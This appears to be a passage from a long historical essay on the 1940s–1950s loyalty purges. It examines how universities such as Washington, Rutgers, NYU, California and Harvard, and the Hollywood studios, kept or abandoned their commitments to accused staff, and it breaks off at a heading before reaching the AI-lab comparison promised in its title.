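# Which institutions kept their commitments during the loyalty purges of the 1940s and 1950s, and what that predicts for AI labs

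## What were the loyalty purges, and who decided who lost their jobs?

The loyalty purges removed thousands of Americans from their jobs in the 1940s and 1950s because of suspected Communist beliefs or associations. They intensified in 1947, as the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union gave way to the Cold War, and faded around the end of the 1950s, though some people could not work in their old professions until well into the 1960s. Americans usually call the period McCarthyism, after Senator Joseph McCarthy of Wisconsin. The name is slightly misleading, because Congress, the president and many employers had been conducting purges for years before McCarthy first made headlines in February 1950.

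Real Soviet spying fueled the fear behind the purges. At least a hundred Communist agents worked inside the federal government during the New Deal and the Second World War, according to teaching slides from America in Class (2013), and their greatest success was passing information about the atomic bomb project to Moscow. The government learned of this from former spies and from Venona, a secret project to decipher Soviet intelligence telegrams. In 1948 the ex-Communist Whittaker Chambers accused Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, who denied the charge and was indicted for perjury. The Soviet atomic bomb and the Communist victory in China followed in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. According to Teaching American History's *Internal Security and Civil Liberties*, these events together contributed to an impression that the United States was losing the Cold War.

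But according to the same slides, most of this espionage ended in the years just after the war, when the government tightened its security. Most of the purging came later, and many of the people purged, such as actors and schoolteachers, had no secrets to give away.

### The government's instruments

The House of Representatives set up its Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC) in 1938 and made it a standing committee in 1945. Standing committees normally work on bills, but HUAC had hardly any, and Robert Carr's *Investigations in Operation* describes it as a permanent "investigating" committee. The historian Ellen Schrecker's *Congressional Committees and Unfriendly Witnesses* describes a typical hearing. A friendly witness listed the Communists in some area of American life. The committee then called those people and asked each one about membership in the party, and anyone who admitted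 to it had to name others. The staff generally had the names already and often read them out for the witness to confirm, so Schrecker concludes that the purpose was exposure. Because a hearing was not a trial, the committee could accuse people without the safeguards a defendant has. By the mid-1950s dozens of bodies were copying HUAC, including Senate subcommittees under McCarthy and Pat McCarran and committees in more than a dozen states.

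President Harry Truman gave the executive branch its own loyalty program on March 21, 1947, when he signed an order requiring a loyalty check of every civilian federal employee and applicant. *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) gave accused employees the right to written charges, a lawyer, a hearing before a board of at least three officials, and an appeal. But investigators could keep their informants' names secret, and the charges had to be only as specific as security allowed. The political scientist Robert Justin Goldstein found in *Prelude to McCarthyism* (2006) that, in practice, most of the accused got very vague charges and no chance to cross-examine anyone.

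Goldstein also gives reasons to think that the program was driven more by politics than by fear of Communists. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in November 1946 after campaigning mainly on the issue of Communists in government. Attorney General Tom Clark told the commission designing the program that the government employed only about two dozen Communists, though he argued that even one was a serious threat. Truman wrote privately, weeks before signing, that "the country is perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned". In public he defended the program as necessary, and many Americans agreed.

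The order also told the attorney general to designate subversive organizations, and in December 1947 Clark published a list of about 90. He took 47 of them from a secret wartime list without re-examining the cases. None of the groups got a hearing, and Goldstein found no evidence that the Justice Department ever adopted criteria for choosing them. The list was officially for judging federal workers, but state governments, defense contractors, the State Department's passport officials and hotels soon used it against people who had never worked for the government.

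Congress also turned to the unions in 1947. Section 9(h) of the Taft-Hartley Act, a labor law, required each union officer to file an affidavit swearing that he was not a Communist and did not believe in overthrowing the government. A sworn statement like this, required for a job or benefit, is called a loyalty oath. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Communications Association v. Douds*, unions could refuse, but those that did lost the benefits and protections of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs workplace elections and hears complaints against employers. Some state employers also had loyalty oaths, and the University of California's was the best known.

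The Internal Security Act of September 1950 was more sweeping. It created a board that could order Communist organizations to register and hand over details of their members and money, and it let the president detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency. Liberals added the detention clause in the hope of sinking the bill, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCarran Internal Security Act of 1950*. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1950), Truman called the Communist danger serious, but he thought registration "about as practical as requiring thieves to register with the sheriff" and warned that the bill would put the government "in the thought control business". Congress overrode the veto, but the act failed on its own terms because none of the 25 organizations it targeted registered.

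President Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman's loyalty program in April 1953 and greatly changed the test. In 1947 a board needed "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was disloyal. From 1951, according to the encyclopedia article *Loyalty-Security Programs*, a "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty was enough. Under *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953), the head of the agency decided whether keeping the person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and heavy drinking and "sexual perversion" counted along with politics. The order closed Truman's review board and made agencies re-examine everyone who had already come through a full investigation. The military, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Coast Guard ran parallel programs that reached contractors' employees and sailors. Many of these people could not do their jobs without a security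 clearance, which is government permission to see secret information.

### Officials accused, employers punished

The government jailed few people during the purges. Schrecker (1994), in *Blacklists and Other Economic Sanctions*, puts the number at roughly 150, most of whom got out within a year or two. The only people executed were Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, in the atomic spying case. Schrecker argues that the purges were effective because they divided the work into two stages. An official body such as HUAC or the FBI identified a suspect, and then an employer, often a private one, punished the person, usually by firing them. In some industries an informal blacklist followed, and other employers agreed not to hire anyone on it.

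The FBI began its "Responsibilities Program" in 1951 at the request of a group of liberal governors who feared being accused of harboring Communists on their payrolls. Agents passed on the bureau's information about state employees orally or on plain, unwatermarked paper that didn't identify its source, so a governor or college president could act on a report without admitting that it existed. Agents delivered 810 of these reports in four years, and Schrecker writes that most had the intended result.

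Splitting the work this way spread the blame. Many of the administrators who did the firing were moderates and liberals who disliked McCarthy and could tell themselves they were only dealing with a personnel problem. Schrecker thinks most of them would never have started political dismissals on their own, but went along once someone told them who the suspects were. She gives self-defense as the main motive. Ideology also contributed, since most of these employers believed Communists were dishonest and unfit for responsible work, and the appeal to national security made an embarrassing act look patriotic.

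If she is right, the employer's decision is the thing to study. HUAC could humiliate witnesses, but it could not dismiss them from a university or a film studio. She estimates that about 80 percent of "unfriendly" witnesses (those who refused to cooperate) lost their jobs, so roughly one in five kept theirs after similar accusations from much the same committees.

It is harder to say how freely employers chose. In several cases the government threatened to cancel a contract unless the company fired a particular worker, which left the employer much less choice than a private college had. Other employers acted willingly, and some welcomed or even arranged hearings because these let them fire left-wing union leaders. Schrecker also argues that the fear of retaliation was probably exaggerated, because the few institutions that kept targeted employees suffered no noticeable harm. That evidence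 is suggestive but not decisive, because the institutions that held out may have been the ones least vulnerable to retaliation.

### Why witnesses took the Fifth

A witness before one of these committees had few good options. Denying everything could lead to a perjury charge, as it had for Hiss. The Hollywood Ten, the screenwriters and directors whom HUAC questioned in 1947, claimed a First Amendment right to keep their politics private and went to prison for contempt of Congress. So from 1948 most unwilling witnesses "took the Fifth," refusing to answer by invoking the constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

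Many witnesses would have talked about their own pasts but not informed on friends. Legally, though, answering some questions could cost them the right to refuse others. Jane Rogers, a former treasurer of the Communist Party in Denver, appeared before a federal grand jury in September 1948. She described her post and said she had given the party's records to someone else, but refused to say whom because she did not want to put another person through the same thing. She claimed the privilege against self-incrimination only later, and was sentenced to four months for contempt. In *Rogers v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence on the principle that "disclosure of a fact waives the privilege as to details". Justice Hugo Black wrote in dissent that a witness who claimed the privilege too early risked prison for contempt, while one who answered a single question might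 already have lost it. Prosecutors soon cited the ruling against a congressional witness in *United States v. Nelson* (1952), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Lawyers advised the cautious course of refusing every question that touched on Communism from the start.

Few people outside the courts understood this. McCarthy called a refusal to answer the most positive proof obtainable that the witness was a Communist, and committee members began asking silent witnesses lurid questions, knowing that the witnesses could not reply. Some large employers, including General Electric and U.S. Steel, publicly adopted policies of firing anyone who claimed the privilege. People who inferred party membership from silence were often right, since the committees chose their witnesses carefully and most were or had been members. But silence was a poor guide to anything an employer had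 reason to care about. Many of these witnesses had left the party years before, and an employer could not tell from silence whether someone was a spy or was unwilling to name an old friend.

### How many people

No one has a reliable count of the people fired for political reasons, because employers hid the firings to avoid charges of violating civil liberties, and the people they fired hid them to find other work. Schrecker told FIRE, a free-speech organization, that as a child she knew only that her sixth-grade teacher was gone, and that she didn't learn he had lost his job for political reasons until she was a working historian.

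Ralph Brown, a Yale law professor, conducted the most systematic survey and estimated that about ten thousand people lost their jobs. He conceded that the figure might be low because it left out rejected applicants, people who resigned under pressure and people whose employers gave some other reason for firing them.

In the federal figures, resignations far outnumber dismissals. The government screened more than five million workers between 1947 and 1956, with an estimated 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations, according to the Truman Library's *Truman’s Loyalty Program*. The resignations alone exceed Brown's total for the whole country, though some of those people would presumably have left anyway. Official counts also vary. In April 1951 the government's review board counted 308 dismissals for disloyalty and 3,103 resignations during investigation, as reported in the New Zealand newspaper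 Press' *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951). A later Civil Service Commission count, described in Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*, listed 8,008 "security risks" who left federal employment, but 5,912 of those cases had nothing to do with loyalty. The program did not uncover a single spy, according to The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’*.

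### The courts arrived late

For most of the period the Supreme Court either declined to intervene or sided with the government. In 1950 it upheld the union affidavit and declined to hear the Hollywood Ten's appeal. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) it upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against teaching or advocating the violent overthrow of the government. But *Dennis* also helped people who invoked the Fifth Amendment. Because Communist activity could be a crime, answering questions about it could incriminate them, and the Court accepted that the privilege applied.

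Relief came only in the second half of the decade. In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled against Brooklyn College's dismissal of a professor who had taken the Fifth, though he never got the job back. The same year, in *Cole v. Young*, it found that the government had illegally fired a food and drug inspector whose work involved no sensitive matters (Today in Civil Liberties History, *Federal Loyalty Program Ruled Not Applicable to Non-Sensitive Jobs*). The Court issued three important rulings on June 17, 1957, which critics named "Red Monday". *Yates* narrowed the Smith Act so that it no longer covered advocacy of revolution as an abstract idea. *Watkins* reversed the contempt conviction of a union organizer who had talked to HUAC about himself but would not name people who had left the movement. *Sweezy* reversed the contempt conviction of a Marxist economist who had refused to answer New Hampshire's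 questions about a lecture.

By then the main academic purge, which Schrecker dates to 1952–1954, was over. Federal judges did not acknowledge that the entertainment blacklist existed until the mid-1960s. An employer deciding what to do about an accused worker in 1950 or 1953 could not claim that a court had left it no choice. Even the later rulings would not have made the decision for a private company, since they limited what the government could do and mostly did not restrict private firing.

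### Four outcomes

Many of these institutions had made commitments, which were rules stated in advance about what they would or would not do, and the accusations tested them. Universities had promised academic freedom, for example, and unions had promised to defend their members' jobs. An institution held if it kept its rule in practice when doing so hurt the institution, and folded if it dropped the rule or stopped applying it. Real cases need more than these two categories.

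An institution *held for everyone* when the accused kept their places regardless of rank and of what they had told the committee. It *held for some* when it defended the people who were easy to defend and let others go. Schrecker describes universities that kept a tenured professor who had cooperated with the university's own inquiry but quietly let junior colleagues' contracts expire. A commitment was *kept in words only* when the institution still professed it but found a reason not to apply it. The *New York Times* fired a copyreader on the foreign desk, citing national security, and said he could have stayed if he had worked in sports. A commitment was *dropped openly* when the institution announced that it would no longer protect Communists or people who took the Fifth.

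Public statements don't help much in distinguishing institutions that kept their commitments to everyone from those that kept them only in words, because both say their principles are intact. A list of who was still on the payroll two or three years later would show the difference, but for many employers nobody kept that record.

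## Which universities kept accused professors, and which dismissed them?

Universities had made firmer promises to their staff than most employers had. Professors with tenure held permanent appointments, which they could lose only for certain stated causes and normally only after a hearing. Universities also professed academic freedom, the principle that scholars should not lose their jobs for what they teach, publish or believe. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the profession's national organization, had issued a statement of principles on it in 1940. So when an investigating committee accused a professor, the university often had a rule to consult, or at least a faculty committee to ask. Universities differed in whether the people with the final say followed the rule or the faculty committee's advice.

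### The University of Washington

In 1948 a committee of the Washington state legislature, chaired by Albert Canwell, held hearings on Communists at the state university. Canwell used testimonials from the university's president, Raymond Allen, and the president of its governing board, the regents, in his reelection campaign, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Academic Freedom Crimson Report*. That September the administration brought charges against six professors before the faculty's eleven-member tenure committee.

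The university's code allowed the removal of a tenured professor on five grounds: incompetency, neglect of duty, physical or mental incapacity, dishonesty or immorality, and conviction of a felony involving moral turpitude. Two of the six, Joseph Butterworth in English and Herbert Phillips in philosophy, told the tenure committee that they had belonged to the Communist Party since 1935. The administration didn't dispute their scholarship or teaching, and it kept their classroom conduct out of the case because it wanted a "clear-cut issue". The committee therefore had to decide whether party membership alone fitted any of the five grounds.

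The University of Washington's *Report of Tenure Committee* records that eight of the eleven members concluded that Communist Party membership was not grounds for dismissal under the tenure code. Five of the eight plainly disliked the party and found it odd that two men would claim protection from a state they hoped to destroy. But they thought that a trial committee had no power to add to the code, and they pointed out that the university had employed Communists for at least thirteen years without taking a clear position on it. They asked somebody with authority to write a policy. The other three of the eight would not join that request because they thought it invited a ban on party members in future. They also rejected the idea that party discipline made a scholar incompetent, since by the same reasoning a university could expel anyone whose religious beliefs contradicted physical science.

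The three dissenters and Allen made the case for dismissal. Two of the dissenters argued that "incompetence" means unfitness, and that a narrower reading would make the committee protect professors who believed the world was flat. Allen argued that a scholar has to follow the evidence wherever it leads, and that because the party allowed no criticism of its basic doctrines, even a sincere member could not be an honest seeker after truth. His argument is a serious one, but it is a prediction about how Communists teach and write, and the administration chose not to test it. Colleagues and students had described both men as sound scholars and unbiased teachers, and the administration did not try to rebut them.

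Allen also reminded the regents that they had never specifically approved the code and could decide for themselves. They voted 7 to 4, according to HistoryLink, to dismiss Butterworth, Phillips and the psychologist Ralph Gundlach. Of the six professors, the committee had wanted to remove only Gundlach. The other three, who had admitted past membership but refused to name anyone else, stayed on probation, according to the University of Washington (1998). None of the dismissed men worked in academia again, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Anti-Communist firings linger on UW's conscience 50 years later*.

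### Rutgers and New York University

Rutgers University in New Jersey had no procedure for such cases when two of its professors, the historian Moses Finley and the physicist and mathematician Simon Heimlich, invoked the Fifth Amendment before Pat McCarran's Senate subcommittee in 1952. President Lewis Webster Jones had a group of trustees, faculty and alumni review the cases, followed by a committee of faculty alone. According to Rutgers' guide to the case files, *Office of the President (Lewis Webster Jones). Group II, Academic Freedom Cases*, the faculty committee advised on December 3 that the university should bring no charges and take no further action. Nine days later the trustees resolved that refusing to answer questions about Communist ties on Fifth Amendment grounds was "cause for immediate dismissal". They gave Finley and Heimlich until the end of the month to comply with this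 rule, which had not existed when they testified. Both refused and lost their jobs.

The governor, newspaper editorials and many alumni had pressed for dismissal. In November Jones had also met FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, and they agreed to share their files on the professors, according to New Jersey Digital Highway. In his public defense, Jones said nobody disputed a professor's legal right to stay silent. He objected to the moral implications of using that right, which he thought reflected badly on a teacher's obligations. His statement became a pamphlet, and administrators around the country requested copies.

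The resolution changed how Rutgers handled its next case. Abraham Glasser, a law professor, invoked the Fifth Amendment before HUAC in March 1953, and Jones sent his case to a law school faculty committee with a list of specific questions. The committee found that Glasser had violated the trustees' policy and that no unusual circumstances excused him, and he resigned. The committee only had to establish that Glasser had been silent, whereas the faculty reviewers in 1952 had asked whether silence made a man unfit to teach.

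New York University (NYU) was private, and no law required it to punish anyone. The first person it dismissed for political reasons, Lyman Bradley, was not a Communist. He chaired the German department and was treasurer of the Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee, which sent aid to refugees from Franco's Spain. The committee's board refused to give HUAC its records, which listed about 30,000 American donors and the people receiving help, some of them still in Spain. A federal court convicted the board members of contempt of Congress in June 1947, and NYU removed Bradley as chairman two days later. It suspended him without pay in June 1948, expecting him to go to prison soon, but he did not begin his three-month sentence until June 1950.

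*Political Activism, Academic Freedom and the Cold War*, by the historian Phillip Deery, reconstructs the rest of Bradley's case from university and FBI files. Chancellor Harry Woodburn Chase told the university's lawyer that he knew of no academic precedents to guide him. Thomas Pollock, the dean who later prosecuted the case, at first recommended putting Bradley back on the payroll during his appeal. The vice chancellor, Harold Voorhis, wanted Bradley's "elimination from our midst", and Chase refused to reinstate him. A faculty committee heard three charges in January 1951. Seven of its ten voting members found that Bradley could be dismissed for the contempt conviction, and two were neutral. The committee voted nine to one against dismissing him for alleged falsehoods, and split evenly on whether he was responsible for an improper student demonstration.

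On March 7, before the university's governing council had heard Bradley's defense, a senior NYU official told an assistant to Hoover that Bradley would be "canned" but that the university had to go through the motions of a hearing. The FBI blacked out the official's name in its memo, but Deery identifies him from other details as James Madden, the acting chancellor. The council dismissed Bradley in June by twenty votes to one, and the dissenter objected only to the wording.

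NYU acted much faster against Edwin Berry Burgum, an English professor and a Communist. He took the Fifth before McCarran's subcommittee on the morning of October 13, 1952, and by one o'clock he had received a telegram suspending him. The board of review in his own college agreed to hear the case, but the council gave it to a university-wide faculty committee instead. That committee voted nine to three that no teacher should lose the protection of the Fifth Amendment. It then upheld, by the same margin, a vaguer charge that Burgum had refused to "tell the truth frankly". On legal advice, he had declined to answer the same questions when his colleagues asked them.

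The prosecution relied on 62 exhibits about Burgum's associations, nearly all from HUAC. Deery (2010) points out in *Running with the hounds* that none of them showed he had ever pushed Communist ideas in class. His department chairman agreed to testify about his teaching and then backed out. The council dismissed him unanimously.

Deery could find no document explaining why Henry Heald, the new chancellor, had acted so quickly. Heald had a reputation for defending academic freedom, but he was weeks into a $102 million building campaign, and he soon added a passage to a fundraising speech assuring businessmen that colleges were not hotbeds of communism. He also seems to have believed that Communists forfeited academic freedom by accepting orders from a foreign power. Both the campaign and this belief gave him reason to act, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

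Columbia University did not suspend two professors who took the Fifth at the same set of hearings. But when NYU fired Burgum, The Harvard Crimson's *Burgum Fired at NYU* listed one of the two, the anthropologist Gene Weltfish, among the other dismissed teachers in the New York area.

### California's oath

Professors at the University of California lost their jobs without being accused of anything. The regents had barred Communists from employment since 1940, and in 1949 they also required a special loyalty oath. Many faculty members objected that the oath was a political test and that it singled out teachers as suspect.

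Opposition to the University of California's loyalty oath was broad at first. But faculty leaders looked for a compromise, and in a March 1950 ballot a large majority endorsed the policy against employing Communists, hoping that the regents would then drop the oath. The regents kept up the pressure, and the vote had weakened the faculty's position. Once professors had agreed that party members were unfit to teach, they could no longer say that a colleague's politics were none of the university's business. They could only argue that the oath was an insulting way to enforce a rule they accepted, and it is hard to ask people to give up their careers over that. Most signed. In August 1950 the regents voted narrowly to dismiss 31 who had not, although a faculty committee had cleared them.

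The non-signers, led by the psychologist Edward Tolman, sued and won on narrow grounds in *Tolman v. Underhill* in October 1952. California's Supreme Court held that the legislature had already settled which oath state employees must take, so the regents could not add their own. The professors could return if they took the state's oath. The court did not decide whether requiring such an oath was compatible with academic freedom.

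### Where accused professors stayed

Sarah Lawrence, a small private college just north of New York City, had the clearest record of standing by a written commitment. Its trustees adopted a statement on academic freedom in 1938 and reaffirmed the statement when the local American Legion, a veterans' organization, began accusing the faculty of communism in late 1951. By the end of the 1950s, the attackers had named eighteen current and former teachers. President Harold Taylor defended his staff in public, and the historian Charles Trinkaus, who took the Fifth about his past in June 1953, taught there until 1970. But Paul Aron, also a historian, took the Fifth in March 1953 and resigned within three weeks. In its proud account of this history, the college attributes his resignation to the hearing but does not say whether anyone asked for it. Most of the others who appeared before the Senate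 subcommittee testified that they had never been Communists, so the college rarely had to defend the kind of witness that Rutgers fired.

The University of Chicago dismissed no professors as a result of a 1949 investigation by an Illinois legislative commission under State Senator Paul Broyles. Chancellor Robert Hutchins rejected guilt by association in his testimony. But the professors under attack denied being Communists, so Hutchins did not have to decide what to do about one who admitted it.

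Some universities found a middle course, in which the accused man kept his salary and lost much of his work. Johns Hopkins put Owen Lattimore, an expert on Asia whom McCarthy had called a top Soviet agent, on paid leave after his perjury indictment in 1952. It kept him when the case collapsed, though it closed the school of international relations that he had directed. Cornell did something similar for the zoologist Marcus Singer, who talked to HUAC about himself but would not name others. After his indictment for contempt the university took him out of the classroom and let him continue his research. (The Institute for Advanced Study also kept J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director after he lost his security clearance.)

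### Harvard

Harvard is the best-known example of a university that stood firm. In 2003 its president, Lawrence Summers, described its defense of its members in the McCarthy period as one of the community's proudest moments. Heller and Rubin-Wills, writing in the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, compared his account with the historical record and found it about half right (*In Trying Times, Harvard Takes Safe Road*).

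In 1949 President James Bryant Conant promised that Harvard would not inquire into its staff's political views. That June, however, he signed a report calling for Communists to be excluded from teaching, as The Harvard Crimson's *On the Record* noted at the time. The two positions were consistent, because Conant thought searching for hidden Communists would do more damage than any Communist who might be found.

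In early 1953 a former colleague told HUAC that Wendell Furry, a tenured associate professor of physics, had belonged to a Communist group at Harvard in the 1930s. Furry told the committee that he was not currently a party member and took the Fifth about the years before 1951. Helen Deane Markham, an assistant professor of anatomy, and Leon Kamin, a teaching fellow, also took the Fifth, before a Senate subcommittee. In May the Harvard Corporation, the university's small governing board, concluded that Markham had never been a Communist and that Furry and Kamin no longer were, and it kept all three.

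The Harvard Corporation called taking the Fifth "misconduct, though not necessarily grave misconduct", and a professor could be dismissed only for grave misconduct. Current party membership would normally count as grave, so Phillips and Butterworth would probably have lost their posts at Harvard as they had at Washington. Unlike Rutgers, Harvard looked into each professor's actual politics and did not treat silence as decisive. This protection was also less secure than it looks. Conant wanted Furry's tenure revoked, according to the historian Morton Keller, and left the presidency that year. His successor, Nathan Pusey, did not think professors should lose their jobs for taking the Fifth, and rejected McCarthy's public demand for Furry's dismissal. Pusey went further than most university leaders in defying McCarthy, "if not as far as he might have", according to the biographer Tye (2020).

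Harvard employed Furry throughout the investigations and his prosecution, but it put a finding of grave misconduct on his record and kept him on probation for three years. He did not become a full professor until 1962. The university also urged him to stop relying on the Fifth Amendment. When McCarthy questioned him and Kamin, both talked about themselves but refused to name others, and prosecutors charged both with contempt. A judge acquitted Kamin in early 1956, holding that McCarthy's subcommittee had no authority to run that investigation, and the government then dropped its case against Furry.

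Untenured people fared much worse. Harvard did not renew Kamin's or Markham's appointment. Kamin went to a university in Canada and, years later, chaired the psychology department at Princeton. McGeorge Bundy, the dean of the faculty, questioned at least five other untenured people about Communist ties, and four of them left. The fifth, Everett Mendelsohn, had never been a party member. Bundy later apologized to him and said his name had come from a list that Harvard bought from anti-Communist groups. At the business school, administrators questioned Raymond Ginger, an assistant professor, after an anonymous tip and asked him to resign when he would not say whether he was a Communist. His wife, who was pregnant then, recalled that Harvard would give them his last month's pay only if the family left the area at once.

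The historian Sigmund Diamond described the same thing happening to him. He said Bundy withdrew the offer of a Harvard post in 1954 after Diamond refused to tell the FBI about other people. Diamond later wrote *Compromised Campus*, a study of how universities cooperated with the intelligence agencies.

Schrecker told the Crimson that Harvard was no better and no worse than any other school. For junior staff the evidence supports her. For tenured staff her judgment seems too harsh on Harvard, which kept Furry, while NYU dismissed Burgum, who had taught there for 28 years. Comparing Furry with Andries Deinum shows the value of tenure. Deinum was an instructor in cinema at the University of Southern California, and his department had just recommended him for promotion. In 1955 he told HUAC about his own years in the party but would not name anyone else, much as Furry had done with McCarthy.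 The university suspended him the next day and did not rehire him.

### Did a common front help?

In the spring of 1953 the Association of American Universities, which represented 37 leading institutions, published a joint statement on the rights and responsibilities of universities and their faculties. Time magazine credited the statement to a committee led by Yale's president, A. Whitney Griswold, and called it memorably clearheaded.

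Much of the Association of American Universities' *A Statement on Communism and the Colleges* (1953) defended the universities. It said that universities, not politicians, should discipline professors, that universities should never act on irresponsible accusations, and that special loyalty tests for teachers were wrong. But it also declared that present membership in the Communist Party "extinguishes the right to a university position". Under the statement, a professor who invoked the Fifth Amendment bore "a heavy burden of proof of his fitness" to teach, and his university had to re-examine him. It held that if legislators abused their powers of inquiry, the remedy was informed public opinion, not "non-cooperation or defiance".

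The Harvard Crimson's *AAU's Statement Upholds Colleges* ranked the AAU's statement among the most temperate and definitive on academic freedom. But the Crimson's *Communists and the AAU II* found it inconsistent, because professors who took the Fifth would at least get a hearing on their competence before a non-political university body, while admitted Communists would be dismissed whatever their competence.

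The statement cannot have caused the dismissals at Washington, Rutgers or California, because they came first, but it probably made later ones harder to resist. The majority of Washington's tenure committee had defended Phillips and Butterworth by arguing that membership alone proved nothing under the code. After the spring of 1953, a president making that argument would have had to publicly contradict the country's leading universities. Harvard's ruling in May drew the same line, as did the policy the University of Vermont's trustees adopted in April. As The Harvard Crimson reported it, Vermont's policy barred any known Communist from the faculty but promised that taking the Fifth would not by itself mean immediate dismissal. Vermont nevertheless dismissed Alex Novikoff, the biologist whose case had prompted the policy.

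The effect on witnesses who took the Fifth is harder to judge. A hearing was better than the automatic dismissal Rutgers had adopted. But the drafters did not explain what would meet the burden of proof, and, as Burgum's case showed, a professor who would not name old friends to Congress was unlikely to name them to a faculty committee.

A different joint position might have protected accused professors. A recent essay in Bunk argues that the association's position mattered so much because powerful universities can survive losing money for defying pressure, while weaker ones might not, so the powerful ones set the course for everyone. If Schrecker is right that universities exaggerated the danger of retaliation, they could have jointly refused to fire people for silence and withstood the consequences. This is a guess, because the leading universities never tried it.

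The AAUP was the obvious body to organize a refusal, but it did almost nothing for years. In its own timeline, it admits to "relative inactivity" from 1949 and "quiescence" until 1955. Bradley's lawyer asked it in July 1951 to investigate the dismissal, but it took up the case only after its general secretary, Ralph Himstead, died in 1955, according to Deery (2010), *The AAUP, Academic Freedom, and the Cold War*. A committee investigated California's oath during the controversy, but Himstead never published its report, according to Academe Blog's *Quincy Wright on Academic Freedom and "Americanism"* (2016). Deery follows Schrecker in mainly blaming Himstead, who wanted to keep the organization politically neutral and had become unable to do his job. One man's failure seems an incomplete explanation, since the AAUP's members could have replaced him.

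The AAUP was late to support accused professors. In March 1956, a special committee reported on 18 institutions and concluded that neither Communist Party membership nor taking the Fifth was enough to prove a professor unfit, though either could justify an inquiry. In April the annual meeting censured California, Ohio State, Rutgers, Temple, Oklahoma and Jefferson Medical College, according to Clymer's *A.A.U.P. States Academic Freedom Standards*. Censure had no legal force, but some professors would not take jobs at a censured university. Delegates from Ohio State called the vote premature. William Heckle of Rutgers thought it had come far too late, saying, "For four long years the Rutgers chapter has fought this fight alone."

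Censure had some effect at Rutgers. The university rewrote its rules on academic freedom, and the AAUP lifted the censure in April 1958. But the board twice refused to reopen Glasser's case, so the new rules protected future professors without helping him.

Active support from the AAUP did not always prevent a dismissal. In 1955 Fisk University, a historically Black university in Nashville, considered firing Lee Lorch, a mathematician and civil rights activist whom critics suspected of Communist sympathies. The AAUP's local chapter and national office defended him, as did many students, faculty and alumni, who argued that the accusation was a cover for punishing his activism. The trustees fired him anyway. According to the AAUP, all the white trustees voted to dismiss him and the Black trustees voted to keep him. The AAUP did not publish its report and censure the administration until 1959.

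## Why did film and broadcasting blacklist people when Broadway largely did not?

An actor accused of communism in 1950 had only a contract, which a company could pay off, whereas a professor could usually appeal to a tenure code or a faculty committee. Entertainment is still useful for comparing institutions because the same performers, facing the same accusations, worked in film, broadcasting and the theater. Film and broadcasting shut many of them out, while Broadway, New York's commercial theater, mostly kept hiring them.

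The fullest account from the time is *Report on Blacklisting* (1956) by John Cogley, a magazine editor. The Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties foundation, commissioned him in 1954 to find out whether a blacklist existed. For the volume on broadcasting, he and his staff interviewed about two hundred people in radio and television. He withheld the names of many blacklisted performers and some executives, so nobody can check several of his most telling cases.

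### Hollywood in the autumn of 1947

In October 1947 the film studios were publicly opposing HUAC. Eric Johnston, president of the Motion Picture Association, which represented the major studios, testified on October 27 and attacked the committee for smearing the industry without letting it defend itself (Variety, 1947). Three days later the committee's chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, abruptly halted the hearings. The director William Wyler told a radio audience that he would no longer be allowed to make his film *The Best Years of Our Lives*, and that fear would lead to self-censorship (ArtsJournal, 2025).

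After the House cited the Hollywood Ten for contempt, the studios stopped supporting them. In the last week of November, Johnston invited studio executives and lawyers to meetings at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. Donald Nelson (1947), in *The Waldorf Statement*, told the independent producers he represented that the policy adopted there was unanimous. The studios' statement said that the ten had "impaired their usefulness to the industry". In the text reprinted in Macmillan's *The Waldorf Statement and the Introduction of the Blacklist, 1947*, the studios promised to "discharge or suspend without compensation" any of the ten they employed. They would not rehire a man until he was acquitted or had purged himself of contempt and sworn that he was not a Communist. The studios later blacklisted other witnesses who defied congressional committees.

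According to Today in Civil Liberties History, the FBI had an informer at the meeting. Variety reported in December that Johnston's association had just issued a pocket-size reprint of his October testimony, in which he attacked the committee. The reprint came out at about the time the association's members began punishing the committee's targets.

No court had yet ruled on the ten, and the statement said the studios did not want to prejudge their legal rights. But the contempt citations had made it riskier to keep them. Cogley blames people "whose primary interest in the films is financial", as opposed to those who made films. This seems too neat, since Samuel Goldwyn and Walter Wanger, both producers, were at the meetings, but he is probably right about the financial pressure. A studio could have a million dollars riding on one picture, so even a small group ready to boycott a writer or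 star was worrying. The studios also feared censorship. Variety's headline on Johnston's testimony had him saying "hands off" to those who threatened government control of film. Nelson's letter reports only a "full discussion of the facts", so it is hard to say which fear was decisive.

Five or six big studios did most of the hiring, so an agreement among them could shut a person out of most of the industry. To work again, a blacklisted person needed "clearance", which meant satisfying the people who had demanded the blacklisting. Cogley found that by 1953 a letter from Roy Brewer, an anti-Communist union leader in Hollywood, was enough to clear a film performer. James O'Neil, an American Legion official, also reviewed letters that the producers sent to the Legion's headquarters, and he worked with his friend George Sokolsky, a conservative newspaper columnist.

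*McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) reports that accusers named hundreds of film professionals. The blacklist also hurt people whom nobody had accused. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) summarizes a 2010 statistical study of artists who were not on the blacklist, by the sociologists Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao. According to the summary, having worked with someone on the list cut an artist's chances of finding work by 13 percent, even if the two had worked together before the list existed. For actors who had worked with a writer who was later blacklisted, the fall was 20 percent. Some of this could reflect other things that colleagues had in common, such as their politics or the kinds of films they made. But if the estimate is roughly right, people could not protect themselves by choosing colleagues carefully, since nobody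 could know in 1945 who would be on a list in 1950.

### Red Channels and the sponsors

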